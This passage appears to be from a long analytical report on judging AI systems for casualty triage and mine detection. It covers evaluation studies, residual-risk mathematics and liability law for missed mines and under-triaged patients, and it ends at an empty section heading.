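An AI's decision can match a trusted person's and still be wrong. Doctors can share a prejudice, and software that copies them will repeat it across thousands of casualties. People may also choose differently in a questionnaire than they would under fire. Their willingness to delegate decisions to an AI is also weak evidence that it decides well, because people often trust systems that turn out to be unreliable.

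Some preferences should not be adjustable. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated, so a commander may not tune the software to put enemy soldiers last on the grounds that they deserve it. Someone must also be accountable for choosing whose values the software copies. I think the method is useful for checking whether software follows a policy that a medical authority has openly adopted, but it can't replace that authority's decision. It also doesn't correct errors of perception, so a man could still die because the software failed to detect his bleeding, however well its values were chosen.

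### Predictions from hospital records

DARPA also ran a data competition in which teams used real trauma patients' records to predict who would need a life-saving intervention, such as a blood transfusion. DARPA's *Predicting the Future of Trauma Care* says the first two events used more than 6,000 cases. In the final, models had to predict interventions hours ahead using data from the first five minutes of pre-hospital care, update their predictions as more data arrived, and adapt their recommendations to limited supplies. The team Disruptors won the $1 million prize.

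In 2025 the organisers compared how the same teams scored with full health records and with vital signs alone. The leading team, MSAI, dropped only from 25.87 to 25.53, while Coordinated Robotics dropped from 26.40 to 24.40. These small losses are encouraging for disaster work, because medics at a disaster site have no access to patients' records.

HSToday's *Teams Developing Datasets to Support DARPA Triage Challenge* describes data from field care, helicopter transport and trauma centres linked to the universities of Maryland and Pittsburgh. These services could treat patients individually. A patient in a helicopter, for example, already has a crew, monitors and perhaps a drip. The records include no one who waited an hour because six medics had forty casualties, so they can't show how well triage models would work in a mass-casualty event.

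DARPA's *Tackling Complex Data* set separate minimums for sensitivity, specificity and lead time (how far in advance a model makes its prediction) for a 2025 prize, so a model could not win by excelling at only one of them. Lead time matters because a prediction made after doctors have begun to act is of little use.

An earlier hospital system shows how misleading a developer's results can be. Hundreds of American hospitals used software from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the software on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

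The software's AUC for ranking patients with sepsis above the others was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the study's alarm threshold, the software detected 33% of sepsis cases and missed 1,709. It raised an alarm in 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of the alarms were correct. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them timely antibiotics, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

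Differences in how researchers define sepsis may explain some of the gap between the two AUC figures. A later Michigan study found that the software's ranking of patients fell close to chance when it could use only data from before doctors ordered a blood culture. Part of its apparent skill therefore came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. The same flaw could affect any triage model that learns from treatment records. Epic released a revised version in 2022, so these figures don't describe the current product.

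### Nurses, language models and chatbots

Emergency departments sort patients every day and so produce far more data than disasters do. American nurses commonly use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared 5.3 million rankings with what happened to the patients afterwards. Nurses had given one of the two most urgent levels to only 65.9% of the patients who later received a life-stabilising intervention.

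The nurses under-triaged 3.3% of all patients and over-triaged 28.9%. The under-triage rate looks low mainly because most patients weren't critical. Black patients were 18.5% more likely than white patients to be under-triaged. A model trained to reproduce the nurses' rankings could learn this difference, and an evaluator who used the same rankings as ground truth would score the model as accurate for reproducing it.

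Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024), in *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults in the Emergency Department*, gave GPT-4 the notes of 10,000 pairs of patients with different severity levels. It picked the more urgent patient in 89% of the pairs. On a sample of 500 pairs, it scored 88% and a doctor scored 86%. But the study used the hospital's own severity rankings as the right answers, so GPT-4 may have been marked correct for repeating the hospital's errors. Choosing the more urgent of two patients is also easier than deciding whether either can safely wait.

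Two independent studies published in 2026 tested the advice that chatbots give to the public. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what they would do, from caring for themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever source they preferred.

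When given the scenarios directly, the models recommended the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average and named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the models chose the right course less than 44.2% of the time and named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people without the models. The models, including GPT-4o, are now well out of date, but newer ones would also need testing with real users, because much of the accuracy was lost in the conversations between users and models.

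In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a health service that OpenAI had launched in January. They wrote 60 cases and varied each in 16 ways, which gave 960 answers. The service under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It recognised typical strokes and severe allergic reactions, but advised some patients with impending respiratory failure or a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two.

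In borderline cases, the AI's advice shifted, usually towards less urgent care, when the description included a friend or relative who played down the symptoms. The patient's race and sex had no significant effect, although the data couldn't exclude differences large enough to matter. The 960 answers are less informative than their number suggests, since the 16 versions of a case share the same illness. Evaluators could easily repeat the test on each new release, as long as they keep some cases unpublished.

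A written case leaves out the patient's appearance and gives the chatbot no chance to ask questions, so the 52% may overstate how often it fails in a real conversation. The figure may also be too low, because doctors who write test cases choose which symptoms to mention, while a frightened patient may leave out the most important one. Neither study involved a shortage of care, so a chatbot could send every doubtful patient to hospital without lowering its score much. A medic with forty casualties has to leave some of them waiting.

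## How much remaining risk do standards accept?

Deminers, like medics with too many casualties, have to decide when to move on. Whenever a team stops searching a field, it accepts some chance that a mine is still there. The first international standards required deminers to remove 99.6% of the mines. Current standards set no percentage and instead require "all reasonable effort", which each country defines for itself.

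### From 99.6% to all reasonable effort

Working groups at a conference in Copenhagen proposed the first international standards for humanitarian mine clearance in July 1996. The United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS) published them in March 1997, as Mansfield recounted in *The International Mine Action Standards (IMAS)* (2001).

Nobody can calculate what share of a field's mines a team has removed without knowing how many were there at the start. Smith, who spent 11 years on the board that reviewed the standards, says in *Why we need standards* that there was no way to check whether 99.6% of mines had been cleared, or even to aim for that figure, because deminers always try to clear everything. A trial with at least 748 targets can support a claim about a method's detection rate, but it can't show what the method missed in a particular field.

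Under a percentage standard, the number of mines left also depends on how many there were to begin with. At 99.6% clearance, a field of 1,000 mines would still hold four, while 25 fields of ten mines each would hold one in total. *Quality and equipment considerations in humanitarian demining* argues that 99.6% was too low to stop mines from remaining the leading cause of death in cleared areas. It proposes searching the same ground with several tools whose misses are independent. Two such tools that each find 95% of the mines would together find 99.75%. But different tools often miss the same mines, so the real gain would be smaller.

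Trevelyan (2000), in *Quality Standards for Demining*, found little intellectual foundation on which to build a replacement. One proposal at the time used a factory inspection method and would have set an acceptable quality level of about 0.3%. The standard for inspecting cleared land later adopted a similar limit of 35 defective square metres per hectare.

The International Mine Action Standards (IMAS) replaced the Copenhagen standards in 2001. Under the current definition, a team has cleared an area when it has removed or destroyed all specified hazards down to a specified depth. The aim is therefore to clear 100% of these hazards, although GICHD's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management of Mined Areas* says teams probably seldom achieve this.

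UNMAS's *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* (2021) officially defines all reasonable effort as a minimum acceptable level of effort. A country has reached this level when spending more would be "unreasonable in relation to the results expected". The standards therefore set no limit on the remaining risk.

National authorities have to set specific rules, such as how deep to search, how small an object to look for and what evidence justifies cancelling an area. They also need a permanent team to deal with ordnance that people find later. If they don't plan for this, UNMAS considers that they have not made all reasonable effort. A search depth that protects people farming today may be too shallow once they buy heavier machinery, so UNMAS's *Residual Risk Management* (2020) calls for reviewing the risk again before land use changes.

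The 2020 note also recommends making the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle from industrial safety that lets people stop reducing a risk when the benefit no longer justifies the extra cost. But the note acknowledges that it was unclear what counted as all reasonable effort in surveys, and that unknown contamination is difficult to predict. GICHD's *Quantifying residual risk in land release* (2025) described assessments of residual risk as still mostly qualitative and subjective, and warned that cautious programmes end up clearing land that is very unlikely to contain ordnance.

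### The 2026 standard on land release

The revised standard on land release, IMAS 07.11, dates from January 2026. UNMAS's *29th International Meeting of Mine Action National Directors and United Nations Advisers* (2026) summarises the changes. The new edition merges two older standards and replaces "non-technical" and "technical" survey with "non-intrusive" and "intrusive" work. Authorities may now release land when the evidence meets national criteria, whatever activity produced it. Angela De Santis, a member of the group that worked on the revision, called this the most important change. Authorities should now judge how strong the evidence is and whether different sources agree, rather than check which steps a team has completed.

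The standard also recognises that remote sensing can serve the purpose of technical survey if the equipment has been properly trialled. A drone could then do some of the work that now requires deminers, dogs or machines to enter suspected ground. But *Land Release Research Agenda* (Rabie and Basto, 2026) reports that the lack of commonly accepted test protocols makes it hard for national authorities to approve remote sensors. Metal detectors are the only detection system with their own test protocol in the international framework, and it dates from 2003.

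Whether a drone survey can stand alone is also unresolved. Rabie Al Jawashi, who founded the Libyan demining group Free Fields Foundation, told the UN meeting that this had been an open question since the group first tried drones in 2016, as had how to accredit drone teams and how much training they need. Rabie and Basto suggest research on the criteria for using remote-sensing data to cancel or reduce land. National policy also has to settle who is responsible for items found after land is released, as Bonnet (2018) advised.

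A sensible national rule would depend on which mines or bomblets surveyors expect to find. Colour photographs could be strong evidence of whether there are bomblets lying on bare ground, if trials on similar ground had shown high recall. They would be poor evidence where there might be buried plastic mines, and adding radar to the drone wouldn't fix this because drone radar also misses most buried plastic targets.

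### From a detection rate to the mines left behind

Suppose fields of a certain kind hold five mines on average, and a team finds each mine with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The average number left is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. If the number of mines per field varies at random around the average (a Poisson distribution), the chance that at least one is left is

1 − e^(−0.25) = 22%

This table gives the same calculation for other cases. The 67.5% is RF-DETR-Large's recall on American images. Of the leading detectors trained on Italian images, it lost the least accuracy.

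| Mines expected before the search | Detection rate | Mines left on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.25 | 22% |
| 5 | 67.5% | 1.6 | 80% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 50 | 95% | 2.5 | 92% |

A dense minefield searched at the old 99.6% standard is almost as likely to still contain a mine as a sparse one searched at 95%. An authority that wants to limit the remaining risk therefore needs both a detection rate and an estimate of how many mines were there before the search.

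The results also change if misses cluster. Suppose the detector finds every mine in 95% of fields and none in the other 5%, where the soil is wet clay. The average number of mines left per field is still 0.25, but the chance that a field has any left drops from 22% to about 5%. However, all the mines remain in those 5% of fields, which look the same as harmless ones because the team finds nothing there.

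### Two proposals for quantifying residual risk

Keeley, a former British Army bomb disposal officer, proposed a numerical limit for remaining risk in the winter 2026 issue of the *Counter-IED Report*. He starts from a rule of thumb used in other industries, that a risk of one in a million per year is tolerable. He also argues that land released after a survey should be as safe as land that deminers have cleared.

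Keeley's method sets the fade-out distance, which is how far deminers keep searching beyond the last item they found. Many programmes set this distance by rule of thumb. Keeley would instead measure the distances between items found in earlier clearances and set the fade-out at six standard deviations from the mean. If those distances are normally distributed, only about two in a billion are further from the mean than that, which is well below one in a million.

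The distances may not follow a normal distribution, though. If mines lie at random over open ground, the distance from a mine to its nearest neighbour will exceed the mean by six standard deviations about 1.5 times in a million. If they lie at random along a track, the gap to the next mine will do so about once in 1,100 times, or some 600 times as often.

The chance that an item lies beyond the boundary is different from a person's annual risk, which depends on how many items there are and how often people go there. Clearance records list only the mines that deminers found, so a type they usually miss would have little effect on the calculated distance. Keeley acknowledges that the method needs plenty of data and doesn't suit places where fighters laid only one or two mines. He calls for research to check whether the pattern holds, and for independent tests of how reliably dogs find mines.

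Keeley also applies the limit to whole countries. Laos has just under eight million people, so one in a million would mean eight casualties a year, and it had 47 in 2023. For the seven provinces where those casualties occurred, the limit would be three a year. The comparison clearly shows donors that a country still needs help. But the count isn't limited to accidents on released land, so it can't show whether survey and clearance teams are leaving too many mines behind.

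Valentine and Hartung (2025), in *Applying the FAIR Model to Quantify Residual Risk in Humanitarian Land Release*, propose measuring the risk in money. Their entry won GICHD's 2025 innovation award for quantifying residual risk. FAIR stands for Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a method from cybersecurity. For mines, the calculation is

expected loss per year = encounters per year × chance that an encounter causes harm × loss per accident

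Valentine and Hartung put a monetary value on a death by using the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. In a survey of Cambodian villagers, it came to about $400,000. If an area causes 0.001 deaths a year on average, the expected loss is $400 a year, which an authority can compare with the cost of further clearance.

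Suppose each mine in the field with 0.25 mines left has a 2% chance of killing someone in a given year. The expected loss is then 0.25 × 0.02 × $400,000 = $2,000 a year. But nobody knows how many mines are left or how often people will step on them. Valentine and Hartung recommend using ranges for such inputs. In their example, the annual chance of an accident is between 0.1% and 1% and the value of a life is between $100,000 and $500,000, so the expected loss is between $100 and $5,000 a year.

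Some decisions are the same across even a fiftyfold range. If clearing the area would cost $500,000, it would not pay for itself at either end of the range, since even $5,000 a year for 50 years is only $250,000. Closer decisions depend heavily on the assumptions. In another of their examples, a national disposal team reduces the expected loss from $250,000 to $50,000 a year, which would justify spending up to $200,000 a year. The small team they suggest costs $300,000, so by their own figures it isn't worth the money. It would be worth it if they had valued a life at $1 million instead of $500,000.

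The same problem arises with inspections of cleared land. The inspections that GICHD (2012) reviewed cost $5.9 million and found about six missed mines by its count, or roughly $1 million per mine. Leaving out the two objects that were not mines raises this to about $1.6 million. If a missed mine has a 2% chance of killing someone each year, it has a 45% chance of doing so within 30 years. Removing that risk is worth about $180,000 at the Cambodian value of a life, and about $4.5 million at the $10 million that Valentine and Hartung give as an example for American regulators. The inspections look wasteful at the Cambodian value and worthwhile at the American one, and better data on mines can't show which value to use.

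### Careful clearance or wider coverage

A clearance programme with a fixed budget may have to choose between searching a small area very carefully and a larger area less carefully. Suppose five square kilometres hold 50 mines, ten in each. The same budget could pay for a slower method that searches one square kilometre and finds 99.9% of its mines, or a faster one that searches all five and finds 97%.

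| | Mines left in released land | Mines left in marked land |
|---|---|---|
| Careful method, 1 km² | 0.01 | 40 |
| Fast method, 5 km² | 1.5 | 0 |

A mine in released land is usually more dangerous than one behind warning signs, because people farm and build there. If it is k times as dangerous, the fast method leaves less expected harm when

1.5k < 40 + 0.01k

which means that k must be less than about 27.

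Keeley points out that mined land poses no risk to people who never enter it, so rough clearance can increase the danger by encouraging them to enter. This is a strong argument for the careful method where signs and fences keep people out. But in some places farmers plough marked land because they have no other land. There the ratio k may be close to 1, which would make the fast method far safer. Surveyors could estimate k by recording how many people already use the marked land and what they use it for.

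The limit of 27 also assumes that the fast method finds 97% of the mines. The limit falls to about 8 if the method finds 90%, to 4 if it finds 80%, and to about 2.5 if it finds 67.5%. An authority that relied on an inflated test score could therefore choose the fast method where the careful one would be safer.

The careful team may return to clear the rest. If it clears another square kilometre every year, the 40 marked mines will be almost gone after four years, while the 1.5 mines left by the fast method may stay in the ground for decades. If each mine is counted once for every year it remains over 30 years, the fast method is better only if k is below about 2.3. If the careful team needs ten years per square kilometre, that limit rises to about 20. Fast methods therefore make most sense in countries where a lot of suspected land is waiting to be cleared, like Ukraine, and least sense where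 a careful team can finish within a few years.

The programme could also use the fast method to remove mines but keep the signs up until a second search. The 1.5 missed mines would then stay in marked land. But farmers would have to wait longer to use the fields, or would use them despite the signs.

### Cowan and Gasser on the use of new technology

James Cowan, chief executive of the HALO Trust, argued for releasing land faster at the UN meeting in April 2026. HALO's workforce had fallen from about 11,500 to 7,500 in less than 18 months, and at the current pace far too many countries would miss their treaty deadlines. Cowan expects a smaller, more skilled workforce to achieve more with new survey tools, better detectors and semi-autonomous machines. He said the 2026 standard gives authorities permission "to cancel land that the evidence says does not need clearing".

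The comparison of careful and fast methods supports Cowan's position where there is a long queue of land to clear and people already use suspected land, because mines that deminers have not yet reached also kill people. It does not support using a fast method whose detection rate nobody has measured.

In the July 2024 editorial *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?*, Gasser argued that the sector should reject AI for detecting individual mines until extensive research had shown it to be reliable "beyond reasonable doubt". Gasser, a consultant with long experience of demining technology, accepted that a drone with AI could find a few types of mine on the surface more than 95% of the time. But he thought near-perfect detection of buried and unfamiliar mines on many kinds of ground would take a monumental effort.

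Gasser called for agreed training data and success criteria, trials that independent specialists could scrutinise, and the same safety requirements that apply to manual clearance. He had seen an earlier wave of enthusiasm, in which funders spent nearly $1 billion on research by 1998 without matching breakthroughs in clearance. He also feared that a failure in mine detection would discredit AI for work where it was already useful, such as translation, planning and teaching people about the danger of mines.

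Gasser's demand for rigorous trials is well founded, because a demonstration in Italy alone would not have shown how much worse the 35 detectors did on American images. Two of his other arguments are weaker. He cited tests in which language models gave false but plausible answers 3–16% of the time, but those figures don't apply to software that finds objects in images. He also warned that a serious error would leave no audit trail. Operators can't trace a neural network's reasoning, but they can store the drone images and check whether the mine was visible.

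Cowan and Gasser both want decisions to rest on evidence, but they differ on how quickly the sector should trust new tools to provide it. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is a suitable requirement if an authority will release a field because a detector found no mines, but it is too strict for a detector used only to help deminers find mines they would otherwise have missed.

### Adding suspect land and cancelling suspicion

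The Cambodian Mine Action Centre and the company NEC used AI to build a map that predicts mine risk from roads, waterways, population, elevation and past mine records. Survey teams use it to decide where to look. A summary in GICHD's report on its 2025 innovation conference reports more than 90% agreement with real mine locations. The summary doesn't give the share of the country that the map marks as risky, which matters because a map that marked the whole country would agree with every mine location.

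The harm is limited if the map misses up to a tenth of the mine locations, as long as surveyors also follow up reports from residents. But if the authorities used it to decide which land to stop treating as suspect, surveyors might never visit the missed locations.

The update formula for an empty disaster search shows how much an AI survey can contribute to each decision. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a suspected area is mined, and the survey would find at least one mine in 60% of mined areas. If it marks a mine and an analyst confirms it in the image, the authority has direct evidence and can record a confirmed hazardous area, even if the software missed other mines there. If the survey finds nothing, the chance that the area is mined falls only to

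0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) = 15%

To bring the chance that the area is mined down to 1%, the survey would have to find at least one mine in 97.6% of mined areas. If the chance were only 3% at the start, the original survey would lower it to 1.2%. Most of the confidence would come from earlier evidence, though, such as years of ploughing without an accident.

Teams would spend even more time on harmless ground if every unconfirmed mark on an image created a new suspected area. Having analysts confirm each report prevents much of this, so an authority that requires it could let AI add suspect land after a modest trial. Before using AI to help cancel a suspected area, the authority could require other evidence that the land is safe and a detection rate measured on the relevant types of mines and vegetation.

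### Safety cases and the decision to stop

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for writing safety cases for machine learning. Developers first describe the system's task and surroundings and work out what the model must do to be safe. They then justify the data, the training, the tests and the way they install and monitor the model in the larger system.

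In a safety case, the developer of a drone detector might claim that the detector reports at least 95% of PFM-1 mines on dry ground with plants less than 5 cm tall, in daylight, from a height of 10 m. The developer would need blind trials at several such sites, with enough mines to support the figure. It would also have to show that operators can recognise when the plants are too tall. A national authority could use the safety case to decide whether the equipment has been "properly trialled", and would know which land the claim doesn't cover.

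Developers choose which arguments and evidence go into a safety case, so independent reviewers need to look for conditions in which its safety claim fails. A well-organised argument also can't make up for a lack of data on missed mines.

Even with an approved detector, a team has to decide when to stop searching each field. From an economic point of view, it should stop when the same work would prevent more harm elsewhere, which is close to UNMAS's definition of "all reasonable effort". In the field with five expected mines, the first search finds 4.75 on average and leaves 0.25. A second search, equally good and independent of the first, would find about 0.24 more mines. The same work in a similar new field would find 4.75, or 20 times as many.

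The team should therefore move on rather than search again, unless a mine in released land is more than 20 times as dangerous as one in marked land. If the second search tends to miss the same mines as the first and finds only half of those left, the ratio would have to be above 38 to justify a second search.

The team's decision should also depend on what it finds. Suppose half of the suspected fields have about ten mines each and the other half have none, so the average is still five. If a search with a 95% detection rate finds nothing, the field almost certainly had no mines. If it finds one or more, the field is one of the mined ones, and an average of 0.5 mines will remain. Deminers are therefore right to extend a search around each mine they find and to leave sooner when they find none.

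This reasoning depends on the 95% being true for the mines in that field. A drone with only a colour camera may find nothing whether or not a field contains buried mines, so the authority shouldn't count its flight as a search for them.

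## Who bears the cost of a missed mine, victim or patient?

When an authority releases land without proof that it is free of mines, the people who use the land bear most of the remaining risk. Whether they receive compensation after an accident depends on the country, who was responsible for the land at the time, and often whether they can prove somebody made a mistake.

Suppose an authority cancels a suspected minefield partly because an AI-assisted drone survey found nothing. Both the software and the analyst who reviewed the images missed an anti-vehicle mine half hidden by grass. Three years later a farmer drives her tractor over the mine. The explosion destroys the tractor, and she loses a leg.

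### From the operator to the insurer

The farmer's most obvious claim is against the organisation that surveyed the field. GICHD's *A Guide to Liability and Insurance in Mine Action* (2011) compares how different legal traditions would treat that claim. A common-law court would ask whether another careful and competent organisation would have worked differently, and whether that would have prevented the farmer's injury. French civil law requires her to prove fault, harm and a causal link. Under Islamic law, someone who causes harm directly must pay compensation even without fault, but an operator that missed a mine would generally be liable only if it was negligent.

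The guide's researchers found no published common-law case about mines or demining, so they reasoned from cases about other accidents, including one in which a shopper slipped on spilled yoghurt. AI makes the comparison with a competent operator even harder because the sector has no accepted test for AI surveys, so a court has no settled practice to use as a benchmark.

The international standard that GICHD quotes protects operators further. An operator is generally liable for a missed mine only if it acted wilfully or with gross negligence, worked without a licence, wilfully broke national rules or grossly departed from the agreed procedure. The text joins these conditions with "and", so a literal reading would require all of them at once. An operator that made all reasonable effort, as the country defines it, is generally not liable.

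This protection is reasonable because no method finds every mine, and an operator that had to pay for every miss would avoid difficult land or charge far more to survey it. But a mine does the same damage after a careful survey as after a careless one. Suppose ten farmers are hurt on released land and investigators find gross errors in only one case. If compensation depends on gross errors, the other nine farmers get nothing, even though the authority accepted the risk on behalf of all ten.

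Donors are harder to hold responsible than operators. In February 2000 a mine killed Mustafa Šahman near Jajce in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, had funded and helped to run the clearance, and the company UNIPAK had supplied the dog teams. Šahman's family sued UNHCR, UNIPAK and the national mine action centre, which had certified the land. The court excluded UNHCR, which had immunity, and UNIPAK, and the mine action centre had to pay. UNIPAK's position resembles that of an AI supplier because it provided the dog teams, while UNHCR's supervisor decided how to use them.

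The final judgment came more than seven years after the death. The family received 43,700 convertible marks (about €22,300), plus interest and legal costs. That was roughly $30,000 at the time, less than a tenth of the $400,000 that Valentine and Hartung used as the value of a life in Cambodia. At $400,000 per life, the previous section's field with 0.25 missed mines had an expected loss of $2,000 a year. If every family sued and won an award the size of the Bosnian one, the same field would cost the authority about $150 a year, so it would have little financial reason to pay for a better survey.

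Responsibility usually passes to the state when it formally accepts the land, but countries differ widely. GICHD's *Integrating Liability into Land Release Frameworks* compares the national standards of Jordan, Laos, Lebanon and Mozambique, and the 2011 guide describes the other countries in this table.

| Country | Rule for a mine found after release |
|---|---|
| France | The state is liable without fault for harm connected with public mine clearance |
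| Croatia (2011) | The state and its mine action centre are liable without fault, and can reclaim the money from an operator found responsible |
| Cambodia (2011) | The state is liable after handover and external quality checks, unless the operator failed grossly |
| Jordan | The government takes over liability when it accepts the land |
| Lebanon | Nobody is liable if the operator made all reasonable effort |
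| Laos | The operator must clear the land again if it fell short; national law decides on compensation |
| Mozambique | The operator remains responsible, subject to national law and its contract |
| Afghanistan (2011) | No law applied; after an investigation, an operator might have to clear the land again or pay traditional compensation |

Even after liability passes to the government, the farmer may still have to prove that officials were negligent in order to be paid. GICHD therefore recommends that the state accept strict liability after handover and pay for any mine accident on the land, regardless of fault. This also avoids long arguments about negligence. A 1966 French law treats mine clearance by public authorities as public works, so victims can claim full compensation without proving fault, although their own negligence can reduce the amount.

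Cambodia's rules in 2011 gave very little protection to villagers who farmed land suspected of containing mines. If they had worked the land with tractors, normally for three years, and found no sign of mines, the authorities reclassified it as safe, so the villagers had in effect tested it themselves. If an accident happened later, the authorities considered nobody liable, although they would then give the land priority for clearance.

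The operator's insurer may owe the farmer nothing even if the operator was negligent. Liability insurance pays only when the operator is legally liable, and GICHD warns that it is unlikely to cover accidents after handover. Many policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force. Many also exclude war risks, and an insurer might count an old mine as one. Professional indemnity insurance covers bad advice but normally excludes bodily injury.

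Deminers have much better cover, because their personal accident insurance pays a fixed sum without proof of negligence. Afghanistan's 2008 standard required at least $20,000 for the death or total permanent disability of a national staff member. A deminer injured by the same mine during clearance could have claimed within weeks, while the farmer would need a lawsuit.

### The software supplier

The farmer could also claim against the company that made the software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes this easier for products that companies place on the EU market, or first use there, after 8 December 2026 (9 December before a correction in May 2026). The directive explicitly covers software, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence.

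A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. A mine detector arguably fits this description, but a missed mine is not automatically a defect. If the supplier stated that its software finds 85% of surface mines in short grass, a single miss there is consistent with that statement. A farmer suing over the miss would have a stronger case if tests showed that the true figure was 60%, or if the supplier had advertised the software as able to declare fields safe. According to UNMAS, one session at the UN meeting in April 2026 dealt with marketing that hides the technical limits of AI in mine action.

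Once the farmer has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose test results and other relevant records, with protection for trade secrets. If the supplier does not disclose them, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect, a causal link between the defect and the harm, or both, if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the farmer shows that they are likely. The supplier can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

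The supplier can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but this would be a weak argument if an ordinary out-of-distribution test would have revealed it. It can also show that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This doesn't help if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update under the supplier's control. An operator may itself count as the manufacturer if it substantially changes the software by retraining it on local photographs without the supplier's involvement and puts the new version into commercial use.

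The farmer's compensation would still be incomplete. EU law excludes compensation for damage to property used only for professional purposes, which probably includes her tractor. A mine can also remain dangerous for many decades, but the right to compensation expires ten years after the product reached the market unless the victim has already begun proceedings.

These rules also apply only to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so they don't help a victim who complains that an operator or hospital used good software carelessly. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and later withdrew, would have made it easier to prove a causal link in such cases. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for new legislation. One Green MEP argued that "if a phone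 charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative", but Parliament is divided over reviving the withdrawn rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in late October in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

### The AI Act and the limits of European law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 aims to prevent harm and does not compensate victims. It classifies emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, along with systems that set priorities for dispatching ambulances, police or firefighters. Software that decides which collapsed building a rescue crew visits first could therefore count as high-risk, but the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't mention mine detection. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, record the system's operation, design it for human oversight and report serious incidents.

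Under the original text, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for triage systems, so a hospital should check which date applies before relying on them.

Most mined countries are outside the EU, so a Ukrainian or Cambodian farmer would normally have to rely on national law. The product liability directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so it does not cover many research detectors. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. This is a large gap, because armies clear mines and DARPA developed its triage robots partly for the battlefield.

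### Blaming the reviewer

The analyst who reviewed the farmer's field is easier to blame than a neural network. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples was the crash of Air France Flight 447, where attention focused on the errors the pilots made after the autopilot disconnected.

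A survey can easily put an analyst in this position. If the analyst has ten seconds per image and sees only the objects the software marked, signing the result makes them responsible for it but adds little protection. The radiologists described earlier missed many rare cancers even under better conditions, so a single miss is weak evidence of carelessness.

Elish's argument should not excuse every reviewer. An analyst who approves images without opening them is at fault, and if such analysts were excused, organisations could use AI to free everyone of responsibility. Investigators can judge fault by asking whether the analyst had enough time, saw the full image and had the authority to reject the software's result. If the analyst found as many mines in hidden test images as experienced colleagues did, the miss was probably within normal human performance.

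Courts can take such conditions into account. In April 2000 a mine killed three children in Sarajevo, and prosecutors charged the director of the mine action centre and the head of civil protection with failing to arrange the urgent marking of the minefield. The court acquitted both. According to GICHD, it noted that there were too few warning signs, that no international standard existed for placing them, and that the minefield maps were only 60% reliable. A reviewer who had worked with software whose miss rate nobody had measured could raise a similar defence.

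The acquittal was fair to the officials but gave nothing to the children's families, who apparently never brought a civil claim. Protecting reviewers from unfair blame therefore works best when victims can be compensated without anyone being found at fault. Under European product liability law, a third party's mistake does not reduce what the supplier owes the victim, which removes one incentive for the supplier to blame the reviewer.

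### Missed victims and under-triaged patients

A farmer injured by a missed mine at least knows what injured her, but when a missed disaster victim or an under-triaged patient dies, the family also has to show that a correct result would have saved the person's life.

Suppose search software should have marked a woman trapped in rubble but did not, and she died. If it had marked her, there was a 50% chance that a crew would have been free, a 60% chance that it would then have reached her alive and an 80% chance that she would have survived the rescue. Assuming she could not have survived any other way, the miss reduced her chance of survival from 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24% to zero. A court that requires proof that the miss more likely than not caused her death would reject the claim, although four such misses would cause about one death on average.

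A similar problem arises when a triage program ranks bleeding patients too low. For example, 60 of 100 bleeding patients might survive with the correct ranking, but only 25 with the wrong one. If all 25 survivors would also have survived with the correct ranking, the error caused 35 of the 75 deaths, or 47%. No family can show that the error more likely than not caused their relative's death, so the hospital pays for none of the 35.

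Some legal systems compensate for a lost chance instead. GICHD describes French law as more open to this than other continental systems. In the triage example, paying each of the 75 families 47% of full compensation would cost the hospital about as much as paying in full for 35 deaths. Some of the money would go to families whose relatives would have died anyway, but the hospital would bear the cost of its error.

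When medics are scarce, treating one bleeding man sooner means treating someone else later, so correcting his ranking may save him but let another patient die. If he was ranked too low and died, a court that looks only at his death would then overestimate the program's overall harm. His family may also never learn that software ranked him, in which case they can't ask a court for the software's records.

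### Testing the remedies

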